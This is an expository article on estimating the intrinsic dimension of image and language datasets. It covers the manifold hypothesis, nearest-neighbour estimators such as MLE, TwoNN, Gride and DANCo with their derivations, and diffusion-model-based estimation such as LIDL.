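# The intrinsic dimension of image and language datasets: how it is estimated, how high it is, and what it implies for learning

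## What the dimension of a dataset means

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its points can vary. The ambient dimension, the number of coordinates used to record each point, can be far larger. A greyscale photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 brightness values, so a collection of such photographs has an ambient dimension of 4,096. If every photograph shows the same cup on a turntable under fixed light, the turntable's angle determines all 4,096 values, and the intrinsic dimension is 1.

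Machine-learning researchers care about this number because, in theory, the amount of data that a learner needs grows very fast with it. They do not agree on its value for any natural dataset. Published estimates for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, run from about 13 to 152. (The same phrase has an unrelated use in deep learning, where the intrinsic dimension of a training objective is the number of directions in a network's parameter space that an optimiser needs in order to reach a good solution.)

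Researchers know the dimension in advance only when they control how the images vary. Tenenbaum et al. (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, used 698 synthetic pictures of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which only the left-right pose, the up-down pose and the direction of the light changed. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built test sets the same way. One extends dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, such as hearts and ellipses, that vary in size, orientation and position. Each shape gives a four-dimensional set of images inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

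### Curved sets and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical way to count the directions in which data varies. It finds the straight axes along which a cloud of points spreads most and ranks them by their share of the total variance. The linear dimension of the data is the number of axes needed to account for nearly all the variance. It equals the intrinsic dimension for a straight line or a flat sheet, but it is higher for a curved set, sometimes much higher.

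Consider a closed curve winding through 100-dimensional space:

$$\gamma(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos 50t,\ \sin 50t), \qquad 0 \le t < 2\pi.$$

The curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$ in 100-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1, because one number, $t$, fixes a point on it. But if the points spread evenly over $t$, the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2. Every principal component then holds exactly 1% of the variance, so PCA needs all 100 to describe the data. The curve is about 1,300 units long but stays on a sphere of radius about 7 by bending through all 100 dimensions.

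Tenenbaum et al. used a simpler example, the "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, and PCA uses only straight-line distance. Their method, Isomap, links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures distance along the shortest path through that network, and finds the flat space that best preserves those distances. On the roll, Isomap's error stopped falling at two dimensions. On the faces it stopped at three, while PCA overestimated the dimension. The three coordinates Isomap found correlated at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 with the two poses and the lighting.

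Any smooth curved set looks flat up close, so PCA on a small neighbourhood can also recover the right dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) that, in practice, curvature and noise leave some variance along the extra axes, so the user has to choose a variance threshold below which an axis no longer counts.

### The manifold hypothesis

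A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension when viewed closely enough around any point. The surface of a globe is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a literal version, in which the distribution that generates the data puts all its probability on a manifold of unknown dimension $d$, with $0 < d < D$, where $D$ is the ambient dimension. A looser version requires only that most of the probability lie close to the manifold.

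Two observations made it seem likely that image datasets have low intrinsic dimension, long before anyone had measured it carefully. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe both. Pixels filled in uniformly at random will practically never form a natural photograph, and a natural photograph remains natural after a slight change in pose or lighting.

Neither observation shows that the dimension is low. The first shows that photographs occupy a tiny share of pixel space, but a set can be tiny and still have full dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, halving the sides of a cube multiplies its volume by $2^{-4096}$ and leaves its dimension unchanged. The second gives only a lower bound on the dimension. Each independent change that keeps a picture natural adds a dimension, and photographs allow a great many such changes, including small ones like moving the creases in a sleeve.

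Compression comes closer to giving an upper bound on dimension. Image generators produce convincing pictures from comparatively short lists of numbers, and compression software discards much of a file with no visible loss. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, cannot raise the dimension of its input. Most neural networks are Lipschitz, at least on bounded inputs, so pictures that a network makes from $k$ numbers have dimension at most $k$. This bound applies only to the network's pictures, since real photographs may also vary in fine detail that the network leaves out.

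There is also a statistical reason to expect data to lie near manifolds. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, analysed a simple model in which hidden variables drive many noisy measurements. As the number of measurements grows, the principal component scores gather around a manifold with the same topology as the space of hidden variables. Correlation and hidden causes are therefore enough to produce manifold structure, but the model does not determine how many hidden variables photographs have.

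### When the dimension varies

Most image collections are unlikely to lie on a single manifold, because all of their images would then have the same dimension. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that we should not expect an 8 in MNIST to need the same number of descriptive factors as a 1. They propose that the data lie on several separate manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{M}_L$ with dimensions $d^{(1)}, \ldots, d^{(L)}$. If all the $d^{(\ell)}$ are equal, this reduces to the ordinary manifold hypothesis.

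Brown and colleagues tested the two halves of the claim separately. To test whether the classes are disconnected, they relied on a theorem that a generator cannot produce a disconnected set of outputs if it passes noise from one connected region through a continuous network. If the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should therefore beat a single generator for all of them. On the MNIST digits, with equal computing budgets, the separate generators scored 13.5 and the single one 19.1 on FID, a measure of the gap between generated and real images on which lower is better. Splitting the data by random labels gave a worse score of 23.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the separate generators did much worse than the single one, and Brown and colleagues attributed this to the small number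 of images in each class.

To test whether dimension varies between classes, they estimated the dimension of each class from the distances between its images. The estimates varied widely between classes in five of six datasets. The exception was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Estimators of this type underestimate dimension when data are scarce, but a bias that lowers the estimate for every class would not by itself produce differences between classes of similar size.

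Dimension can also vary within one connected object. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) estimated the dimension of a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge as one along the main cables, two on the surface of the bridge and three where the cables meet the columns. Tenenbaum et al. had earlier expected the dimension to vary across images of handwritten 2s, and they found thin tendrils of images extending from the main mass, along each of which an extra stroke or ornament becomes more exaggerated.

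In *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, Wang and Wang (2024) generalize this by proposing that image data lie on a CW complex. This is, roughly, a finite collection of bounded manifolds glued together so that the boundary of each consists of lower-dimensional pieces, as a solid cube has faces, edges and corners. They illustrated the idea with 50,000 images of 16 by 16 pixels, each showing a rectangle governed by one parameter and a disk governed by another. Two parameters should make the dataset two-dimensional, but one of them stops affecting the image when the disk covers the rectangle or either shape slides off the canvas. The estimated local intrinsic dimension, meaning the dimension near a given point, was below 1.5 at 27% of the images.

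Ordinary photographs offer many versions of the same effect. A beard adds directions that a clean-shaven face lacks, deep shadow hides whatever moves inside it, and a distant school bus shrinks to a few yellow pixels. To test natural images, Wang and Wang derived a quantity from the scatter of local estimates $\hat d$, each based on a point's $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$I_k = \frac{(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(1/\hat d)}{\mathrm{E}(1/\hat d)^2}.$$

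$I_k$ should be close to 1 for points spread smoothly over a manifold, and it was for random ellipsoids. It was 17.25 at $k = 100$ for the two-shape images, and well above 1 for every class tested in six natural datasets, though MNIST was less extreme than the others. However, 100 neighbours is a fifth of a class in CIFAR-100, and if the density of images varies within so large a neighbourhood, this will also scatter the estimates, even on a true manifold. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a smoothly populated manifold than against a manifold of any kind.

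### Dimension at a single point

If the dimension can change from one photograph to the next, its definition has to work at one point. The pointwise dimension, which Lai-Sang Young introduced in 1982, does this. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that generates the data and $B(x,r)$ the ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$, so that $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a new data point falls within distance $r$ of $x$. Then

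$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Near a point on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the probability inside a small ball of radius $r$ is about $c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$. Its logarithm is about $\log c + d \log r$. Dividing by $\log r$ gives $d + \log c / \log r$, and the second term goes to zero as $r$ does.

Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside it by $2^d$. The number doubles on a curve, quadruples on a sheet, and grows 1,024-fold in ten dimensions. High dimensions are hard to measure because few neighbours remain at smaller radii. In ten dimensions, a point with 1,000 neighbours within some radius has about one within half that radius.

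Mathematicians have other definitions, including the Hausdorff and box-counting dimensions, which measure how the number of small pieces needed to cover a set grows as the pieces shrink. Binnie and colleagues show that the usual definitions agree on a smooth manifold. They differ on a union of manifolds with different dimensions. The Hausdorff dimension of the whole equals that of its highest-dimensional part, as Schulte and Rügamer note, while the pointwise dimension has a separate value for each part.

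### Why recorded data have dimension zero

Taken literally, the definition gives every real dataset dimension zero. In a finite set of points, each point $x$ has some fixed probability $c > 0$. Every ball around $x$ contains $x$, so its probability is at least $c$. As $r$ shrinks, the numerator stays bounded while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero. Binnie and colleagues note that one can always draw a curve through every point of a finite dataset, or treat the points as a zero-dimensional set. They conclude that only the underlying distribution has an intrinsic dimension.

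Collecting more data does not always help, because some distributions are themselves discrete. An 8-bit image allows 256 values per pixel, so the number of possible 28-by-28 MNIST images is finite, at $256^{784}$. Text consists of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the set of all finite token strings and the set of all internal states that a language model computes from them both have dimension zero.

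They do not extend the result to images. They argue that light varies continuously and is rounded only when a camera records it, whereas no smooth path leads from one word to another. This is a good reason to imagine a continuous distribution behind photographs and ask what its dimension is. But estimators cannot access that distribution, because every algorithm receives the rounded pixels.

Every practical value is therefore a dimension at some scale. Instead of taking the limit, one counts the neighbours $N_1$ and $N_2$ within two radii $r_1 < r_2$ and computes

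$$d \approx \frac{\log (N_2/N_1)}{\log (r_2/r_1)}.$$

The measured dimension depends on the radii and the number of points. If 100 points are spaced evenly in $t$ along the curve above in 100-dimensional space, every pair lies 10.0 or 10.1 apart, and those distances give no sign of a curve. With 10,000 points, each has 14 neighbours within distance 1 and 30 within distance 2, which is close to the doubling expected for a one-dimensional set.

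A dimension measured at a chosen scale can be informative even for discrete data. In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics*, Macocco, Glielmo and colleagues (2022) counted neighbours among DNA sequences of roughly 100 to 300 letters, using the number of differences between two sequences as the distance. They found a dimension of about 2 at distances between 15 and 40. They interpret this to mean that the 20 or so mutations separating two similar sequences do not happen independently, because evolution prevents variation in about 18 of the 20 directions.

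The same data can also have different dimensions at different scales. The particle physics paper *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) illustrates this with a noisy curve in three-dimensional space. From far away it looks like a point, with dimension zero. Closer in it looks like a curve, with dimension one, and closer still the noise makes it look like a solid, with dimension three. For this reason, *Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) treats "the dimension of a data set" as unclear until someone specifies a scale. In 64-by-64 grayscale photographs, independent sensor noise spreads the points in all 4,096 directions, so the dimension is 4,096 at radii smaller than the noise.

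## Estimating dimension from distances between data points

Counting neighbours within two radii, as above, uses only two numbers from each neighbourhood. Distance-based estimators instead use the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. They infer the dimension from how similar these distances are, because the distances become more nearly equal as the dimension rises. If points fill a disc evenly, half of them lie in the outer 29% of its radius, compared with the outer 7% for a ten-dimensional ball.

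### The MLE estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this bunching into a formula now usually called the MLE estimator. Let $T_j$ be the distance from $x$, one of $n$ data points, to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Levina and Bickel assume that within some small radius $R$ of $x$ the data lie on a nearly flat $d$-dimensional patch with constant density $f$. A ball of radius $t \le R$ around $x$ then contains $c\,t^d$ other points on average, where $c = n f V_d$ and $V_d$ is the volume of the $d$-dimensional unit ball.

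Now let the ball grow from radius 0 to $R$. If it holds only a small share of the dataset, new points enter it approximately as a Poisson process, a stream of independent random arrivals. The rate of arrival is the derivative of the expected count:

$$\lambda(t) = c\,d\,t^{d-1}.$$

The log-likelihood of a Poisson process is the sum of $\log\lambda$ at the observed arrivals minus the total expected number of arrivals. For $N$ neighbours within $R$ it is

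$$\log L(c,d) = N\log c + N\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log T_j - c\,R^d.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c\,R^d = N$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{d} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log T_j - c\,R^d\log R = 0,$$

and replacing $c\,R^d$ by $N$ leaves $1/d$ equal to the mean of $\log(R/T_j)$. In practice one fixes the number of neighbours $k$ and sets $R = T_k$. The $k$-th term is then $\log 1 = 0$, and averaging the other $k-1$ gives

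$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\log(T_k/T_j)}.$$

The unknown density has dropped out along with $c$, and because only ratios of distances remain, the units do not matter either.

*Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) reaches the same formula by treating the $k-1$ inner neighbours as random draws from a ball of radius $T_k$. A draw lands within distance $t$ of the centre with probability $(t/T_k)^d$. If $T$ is the draw's distance from the centre, then $\log(T_k/T)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, so the average of these logarithms over the $k-1$ neighbours estimates $1/d$.

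Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$th neighbour, the natural logarithms of $1.00/T_j$ for the first four are 0.223, 0.105, 0.051 and 0.020. Their average is 0.100, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal of that average, 10.

The estimate of 10 is very uncertain. Levina and Bickel show that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ makes the estimate at a single point unbiased, with variance about $d^2/(k-3)$. At $k=5$ the standard deviation is therefore about 71% of the dimension. Dividing by $k-2$ also changes the estimate from the same five distances to 7.5. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) divides by $k$, which gives 12.5. By $k=20$ the three versions differ by about 10% at most, but anyone comparing published estimates at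 $k=3$ or $k=5$ should check which divisor the software uses.

### Why the inverses are averaged

A single neighbourhood says little, so the next step is to combine the estimates from all $n$ points. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the local estimates, then averaged the results over $k = 10$ to $20$. In a 2005 comment, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out that this does not follow from the likelihood. If every point has the same $d$ and the neighbourhoods are roughly independent, their log-likelihoods add up. Maximising the sum, with a separate density constant for each point, gives

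$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)}.$$

If two points have local dimension estimates of 5 and 20, the ordinary mean is 12.5. The inverses of the estimates, 0.20 and 0.05, average 0.125, so the combined estimate is 1/0.125 = 8.

It is better to average the inverses of the local estimates than the estimates themselves. Each inverse is a mean log ratio, which is an unbiased estimate of $1/d$, but its reciprocal is not an unbiased estimate of $d$. When a few neighbours lie at almost equal distances, the mean log ratio is close to zero and its reciprocal is very large. Under the Poisson model, the ordinary mean of the local estimates has an expected value of $d(k-1)/(k-2)$, which is 12.5% too high at $k=10$, twice the true dimension at $k=3$, and infinite at $k=2$. Levina and Bickel attributed the unreasonably high estimates they saw at very small $k$ to the Poisson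 approximation, but the averaging alone would produce them.

Dividing by $k-2$ also removes this bias but gives a noisier result. At $k=4$, if the points are treated as independent, the ordinary mean of the corrected estimates has about three times the variance of the combined estimate, which averages the inverses. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) therefore averaged the inverses in all their measurements of image datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*.

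MacKay and Ghahramani's argument requires all the data to have the same dimension. If half of a dataset has dimension 5 and the other half dimension 20, the harmonic mean, 8, is no more correct than the arithmetic mean, 12.5, and the local estimates are more informative than any average of them.

### TwoNN

The MLE assumes that the density around each point is constant out to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes this only out to the second neighbour. For each point, it uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of the distances to the second and first nearest neighbours.

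Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, set out the reasoning. Draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches the first neighbour, and a shell from there to the second. Their volumes are

$$v_1 = V_d\,r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = V_d\,(r_2^d - r_1^d).$$

In a Poisson process of constant density, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. For two such variables, the probability that $v_2$ exceeds $s$ times $v_1$ is $1/(1+s)$. Since $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$, the ratio $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ when $v_2/v_1$ exceeds $m^d - 1$, and so

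$$P(\mu > m) = \frac{1}{1 + (m^d - 1)} = m^{-d}, \qquad m \ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent $d$. Half of all points should have a ratio above $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.035 in twenty.

Taking logarithms gives $-\log P(\mu > m) = d\log m$, which is a straight line through the origin with slope $d$ when plotted against $\log m$. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, replace the probability with the share of points whose ratio is larger, and fit the line by least squares. They suggest discarding roughly the largest 10% of ratios, which tend to come from points where the density is not locally constant. Maximum likelihood instead gives $\hat d = (n-1)/\sum_i \log\mu_i$. Apart from having $n-1$ in place of $n$, this is the MLE estimator at $k=2$ when the inverses of the local estimates are averaged.

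With 10,000 points, the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN would have a standard error of about 1% if the points were independent. They are not quite independent, because nearby points share neighbours, but sampling error is seldom the main problem. TwoNN's weakness is that it measures dimension only at the smallest scale in the data, where noise has the most influence. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a curve in three-dimensional space and added random noise to each coordinate. TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.99, although the curve without noise is one-dimensional.

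### Gride

To reduce the effect of noise, Facco and colleagues proposed thinning the dataset so that the nearest remaining neighbours are farther away. This discards most of the data. With five of the 5,000 points left, the 95% confidence interval for the noisy curve ran from 0.69 to 4.37. Denti and colleagues' method, Gride (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), keeps every point and instead compares the distances to two farther neighbours, of orders $n_1 < n_2$.

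The derivation extends the one for TwoNN. The ball out to neighbour $n_1$ is a sum of $n_1$ independent exponential volumes, and the shell from there to neighbour $n_2$ is a sum of $n_2 - n_1$ more. The ball's share of the total, $u = (r_{n_1}/r_{n_2})^d$, therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n_1$ and $n_2 - n_1$. Substituting $u = \mu^{-d}$, where $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$, gives the density

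$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ it reduces to the Pareto law of TwoNN. In general no formula gives the best $d$, but the log-likelihood is concave in $d$, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the maximum.

Denti and colleagues recommend $n_2 = 2n_1$. The ball that reaches a point's $n_2$-th neighbour then holds twice as many neighbours as the ball that reaches its $n_1$-th, so $d$ is roughly $\log 2/\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the ratio of the larger radius to the smaller. If the twentieth neighbour is typically 1.07 times as far away as the tenth, the dimension is about 10.

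Gride requires constant density out to neighbour $n_2$, as the MLE estimator does with $k = n_2$. Denti and colleagues argue that Gride comes closer to meeting the other requirement, that points be independent, because it uses only two distances from each neighbourhood and different points are less likely to share the same neighbours.

On the noisy curve, Gride gave 3.01 with neighbours 2 and 4, 2.70 with 100 and 200, 1.56 with 250 and 500, and 0.997 with 750 and 1,500. The last estimate is close to the curve's true dimension of 1, but a user who did not know the answer would have to decide which estimate to believe. The usual advice is to increase the neighbour orders until the estimate levels off. The confidence intervals do not help, because they reflect only sampling error under the model, not noise. With neighbours 250 and 500, the interval ran from 1.557 to 1.562, which excludes the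 true dimension.

### Correlation dimension and local PCA

Correlation dimension, which Grassberger and Procaccia introduced in 1983 to study chaotic systems, is older and does without a model of neighbour distances. Compute the share of all pairs of points that lie closer than $r$:

$$C(r) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert < r\}.$$

For small $r$, $C(r)$ grows like $r^d$, so the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ estimates the dimension $d$. This is equivalent to the two-radius count of the previous section with the counts pooled over all points, so dense regions affect the estimate more because they contribute more pairs.

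The method assumes that the curve has a straight stretch and that the user can find it. When Levina and Bickel tried it on 481 video frames of a rotating hand, the curve had two straight stretches, one giving a dimension of 19.7 and the other 3.9.

Local PCA, which applies principal component analysis to the neighbourhood of each point, goes back to Fukunaga and Olsen in 1971. It uses the positions of the neighbours as well as their distances, and averages the number of axes found in each neighbourhood. Fukunaga and Olsen's rule counts an axis if the variance along it exceeds 5% of the largest variance. In the experiments of Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, local PCA with this rule often beat most of the alternatives.

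A newer version of local PCA needs no threshold. Points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional unit ball have variance $1/(d+2)$ along each of $d$ axes and zero along the rest, so this version chooses the $d$ whose predicted variances are closest to the observed ones. Both versions assume that each neighbourhood is nearly flat and that the noise is small compared with the neighbourhood's width. A point and its $k$ neighbours span at most $k$ dimensions, so local PCA with 20 neighbours cannot return an estimate above 20.

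### Angles between neighbours

The angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours also depend on dimension. In high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between them averages $1/d$, so in 100 dimensions a typical angle is within about six degrees of a right angle.

Expected simplex skewness, which Johnsson and colleagues published in 2015, estimates dimension from the shapes of triangles. In its simplest form, as Binnie and colleagues describe it, each triangle has one corner at the centre of a neighbourhood and the other two at neighbouring points. The method divides the triangle's area by the area it would have if the angle at the centre were a right angle, which gives the sine of that angle. For points spread evenly in a flat ball, the expected sine is 0.637 in two dimensions,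 0.946 in ten and 0.974 in twenty. The method estimates the dimension by comparing these values with the observed average, which gives more weight to triangles with longer sides. The expected values get closer together as they approach 1, so a small error in the average changes the estimate more in high dimensions.

DANCo (dimensionality from angle and norm concentration) combines angles with distances. For each point, it records the ratio of the distances to the first and the $(k+1)$-th neighbours and all the angles between pairs of neighbours, then summarises the angles by their mean and their concentration around it. It simulates $n$ points in a ball of each candidate dimension, computes the same statistics, and chooses the dimension whose simulated statistics are closest to the real ones. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference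 between two probability distributions, summed over distances and angles.

The simulation is useful because it has the same shortage of points as the data. According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026), distance-based estimates tend to be too low and angle-based ones too high, and matching both against simulations partly cancels the errors. Simulating a dataset for each candidate dimension takes computing time, but a faster variant interpolates between stored simulations.

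DANCo assumes that neighbourhoods in the data resemble neighbourhoods in an evenly filled ball. Photographs that differ in contrast may break this assumption, because high-contrast images lie farther from the average image, which distorts the angles between neighbours. Huang and colleagues reproduced the problem with simulated points of dimension 70 whose distances from the centre varied widely. DANCo's original objective estimated their dimension at 22.8. Allowing the mean angle to differ from that in DANCo's reference simulation raised the estimate to 66.7.

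### A universal estimator

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, return to the two nearest neighbours but average a different function of the ratio. For each point they compute $-\log\log(r_2/r_1)$. Under the Pareto law, $d\log(r_2/r_1)$ follows a standard exponential distribution, and the negative logarithm of such a variable has mean $\gamma \approx 0.577$, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Therefore

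$$\mathrm{E}\left[-\log\log\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right] = \log d + \gamma,$$

and the estimate is the exponential of the average minus 0.577.

Ong and colleagues prove that the average converges to $\log d + \gamma$ as the sample grows if the points are independent draws from a single smooth $d$-dimensional manifold and the density on it is bounded above and stays above some positive minimum. The limit does not otherwise depend on the distribution of the data, a property they call universality. The density need not be constant, because in a large enough sample it hardly changes between a point and its second neighbour. The result does not cover noise or a union of manifolds of different dimensions. On a dataset split equally between dimensions 5 and 20, the formula would tend towards the geometric mean, 10.

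Earlier work had already proved the same guarantee for the MLE estimator. Ong and colleagues attribute the method's better accuracy to the double logarithm, which damps extreme values, whereas the MLE estimator at $k=2$ averages $1/\log(r_2/r_1)$, which becomes very large when the two distances are almost equal. This explains an advantage over the ordinary mean of local estimates, but not over averaging inverses, which averages $\log(r_2/r_1)$ across points before taking the reciprocal. If the Poisson model held exactly, averaging inverses at $k=2$ would have a standard error about 22% smaller than that of the double-logarithm method.

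The theorem describes the limit of infinite data. Ong and colleagues found that at practical sample sizes the average rises more slowly than $\log d$, so they fit a slope and an intercept to simulated Gaussian data of known dimension and used them to convert the average into a dimension. For 1,000 points and dimensions 1 to 20, the slope was 0.911 and the intercept 0.703. The fit changes with the range of dimensions simulated, so the user needs a rough idea of the dimension beforehand. Ong and colleagues simulated dimensions 1 to 20 for test shapes and 10 to 40 for most real datasets.

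### Choices in practice

Increasing the number of neighbours, $k$, makes each local estimate more certain and less affected by noise, but it also enlarges the neighbourhood, which makes the assumptions of flatness and constant density less plausible. In simulations by Levina and Bickel, the estimate was near the truth by $k=10$ and drifted downward as $k$ grew, more so in higher dimensions and smaller samples. Pope and colleagues, citing MacKay and Ghahramani, describe a bias that goes upward with $k$. The estimate can move either way because a neighbourhood that reaches the edge of the data contains too few points, which lowers the estimate, while one that reaches the next layer of a rolled-up sheet includes extra points, which raises it. It is safest to report estimates for several values of $k$. Pope and colleagues used 3, 5, 10 and 20, and their estimate for MNIST rose from 7 to 13 across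 that range.

**The distance measure.** Every formula above requires that the number of points within a small distance $r$ grow as $r^d$. Straight-line distance satisfies this on a smooth manifold because it agrees with distance along the surface at short range. Squared distance, which nearest-neighbour software often returns to save time, does not satisfy it. Squaring doubles every log ratio and so halves the estimated dimension. Cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, has the same effect, because for vectors of unit length it equals half the squared straight-line distance. Taking the square root first corrects the estimate in both cases.

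**Anchor points.** Finding the neighbours of every image in a set of a million means comparing about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs. Pope and colleagues instead choose a random subset of images as anchors, search the whole dataset for each anchor's neighbours, and average over the anchors. With 10,000 anchors this takes about $10^{10}$ comparisons and leaves the expected result unchanged. Shrinking the dataset itself would push the neighbours farther away, so the dimension would be measured at a larger scale. Ong and colleagues also use anchors, 2,500 of them, which adds about half a percentage point to the average error on their test shapes.

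If an image appears twice in a dataset, the distance from each copy to its nearest neighbour is zero, so $\log(T_k/T_1)$ is infinite and the local estimate of dimension is zero. One such pair among the points being averaged makes the average of the inverse local estimates infinite, and the overall estimate is then zero. The ordinary mean of the local estimates hides the problem, since each copy only adds a zero to the sum. Removing exact copies is easy to justify, because independent draws from a continuous distribution never coincide.

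Near-copies, such as the same photograph saved twice with different compression, are harder to handle. A near-copy at 1% of the distance to the $k$-th neighbour adds a log ratio of 4.6, compared with an average of 0.1 in ten dimensions. Deleting it raises the estimate, but so does deleting genuine close neighbours, and the user has to choose the distance at which two images count as the same.

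## Estimating dimension with a trained generative model

Distance-based estimators need several data points close to the point of interest, and in high dimensions a dataset rarely contains them. Model-based estimators avoid this problem by estimating the dimension from a generative model, a neural network trained to produce new data that resemble a dataset. A good model also describes the space between the recorded points, so the quality of the estimate depends on how accurately the network does this.

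Most of these estimators use a diffusion model. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of a data point $x$, then give the network the noisy point $\tilde x = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ and the value of $\sigma$. The network learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps.

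The score of the noisy data's density $p_\sigma$ is the gradient $s_\sigma = \nabla \log p_\sigma$, which points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. The best possible prediction of $\varepsilon$ is $-\sigma s_\sigma(\tilde x)$, so a network that predicts noise well also gives an estimate of the score at every noise scale.

### A flat plane in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose the data fill a flat 100-dimensional plane in this space evenly, and that the plane is much wider than the noise scale. Noise moves each point along the plane in 100 directions and off it in the other 2,972. Movement along the plane leaves the density unchanged, because for every point that leaves a patch another arrives. Movement off the plane spreads the data over a wider layer and thins them out. If $y$ is a noisy point's displacement from the plane,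 then

$$\log p_\sigma = c - (D-d)\log\sigma - \frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad s_\sigma = -\frac{y}{\sigma^2},$$

where $D = 3{,}072$, $d = 100$ and $c$ does not depend on $\sigma$ or on the point. The score points straight back to the plane.

At a point on the plane, $y = 0$, so doubling the noise scale $\sigma$ lowers the log density by $2{,}972 \times \ln 2$, or about 2,060. The log density is linear in $\log\sigma$, with slope $d - D = -2{,}972$. Adding $D = 3{,}072$ to the slope gives the dimension, $d = 100$.

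### LIDL

Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, turned this slope into an estimator. They proved that at any point $x$ on a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, as the noise scale shrinks,

$$\log p_\sigma(x) = (d - D)\log\sigma + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a remainder that stays bounded. The density of the data on the manifold need not be constant, but near $x$ it must stay above some positive minimum.

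The proof splits the data into points within distance $\sqrt\sigma$ of $x$ and points farther away. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the farther points end up many standard deviations from $x$ and contribute almost nothing to the noisy density there. Within $\sqrt\sigma$, a smooth manifold departs from its tangent plane by at most a constant times $(\sqrt\sigma)^2 = \sigma$, which is a fixed number of standard deviations. Curvature can therefore change the density only by a bounded factor, so the density grows like $\sigma^{d-D}$, as it does for a flat plane.

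To apply the theorem, a user adds noise to the whole dataset at several scales and trains a separate density model on each noisy copy. The user then evaluates the log density at $x$ under every model, fits a straight line to these values against $\log\sigma$, and adds $D$ to the slope. Tempczyk and colleagues used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that transform data into a standard Gaussian, so the change-of-variables formula gives the density of any point.

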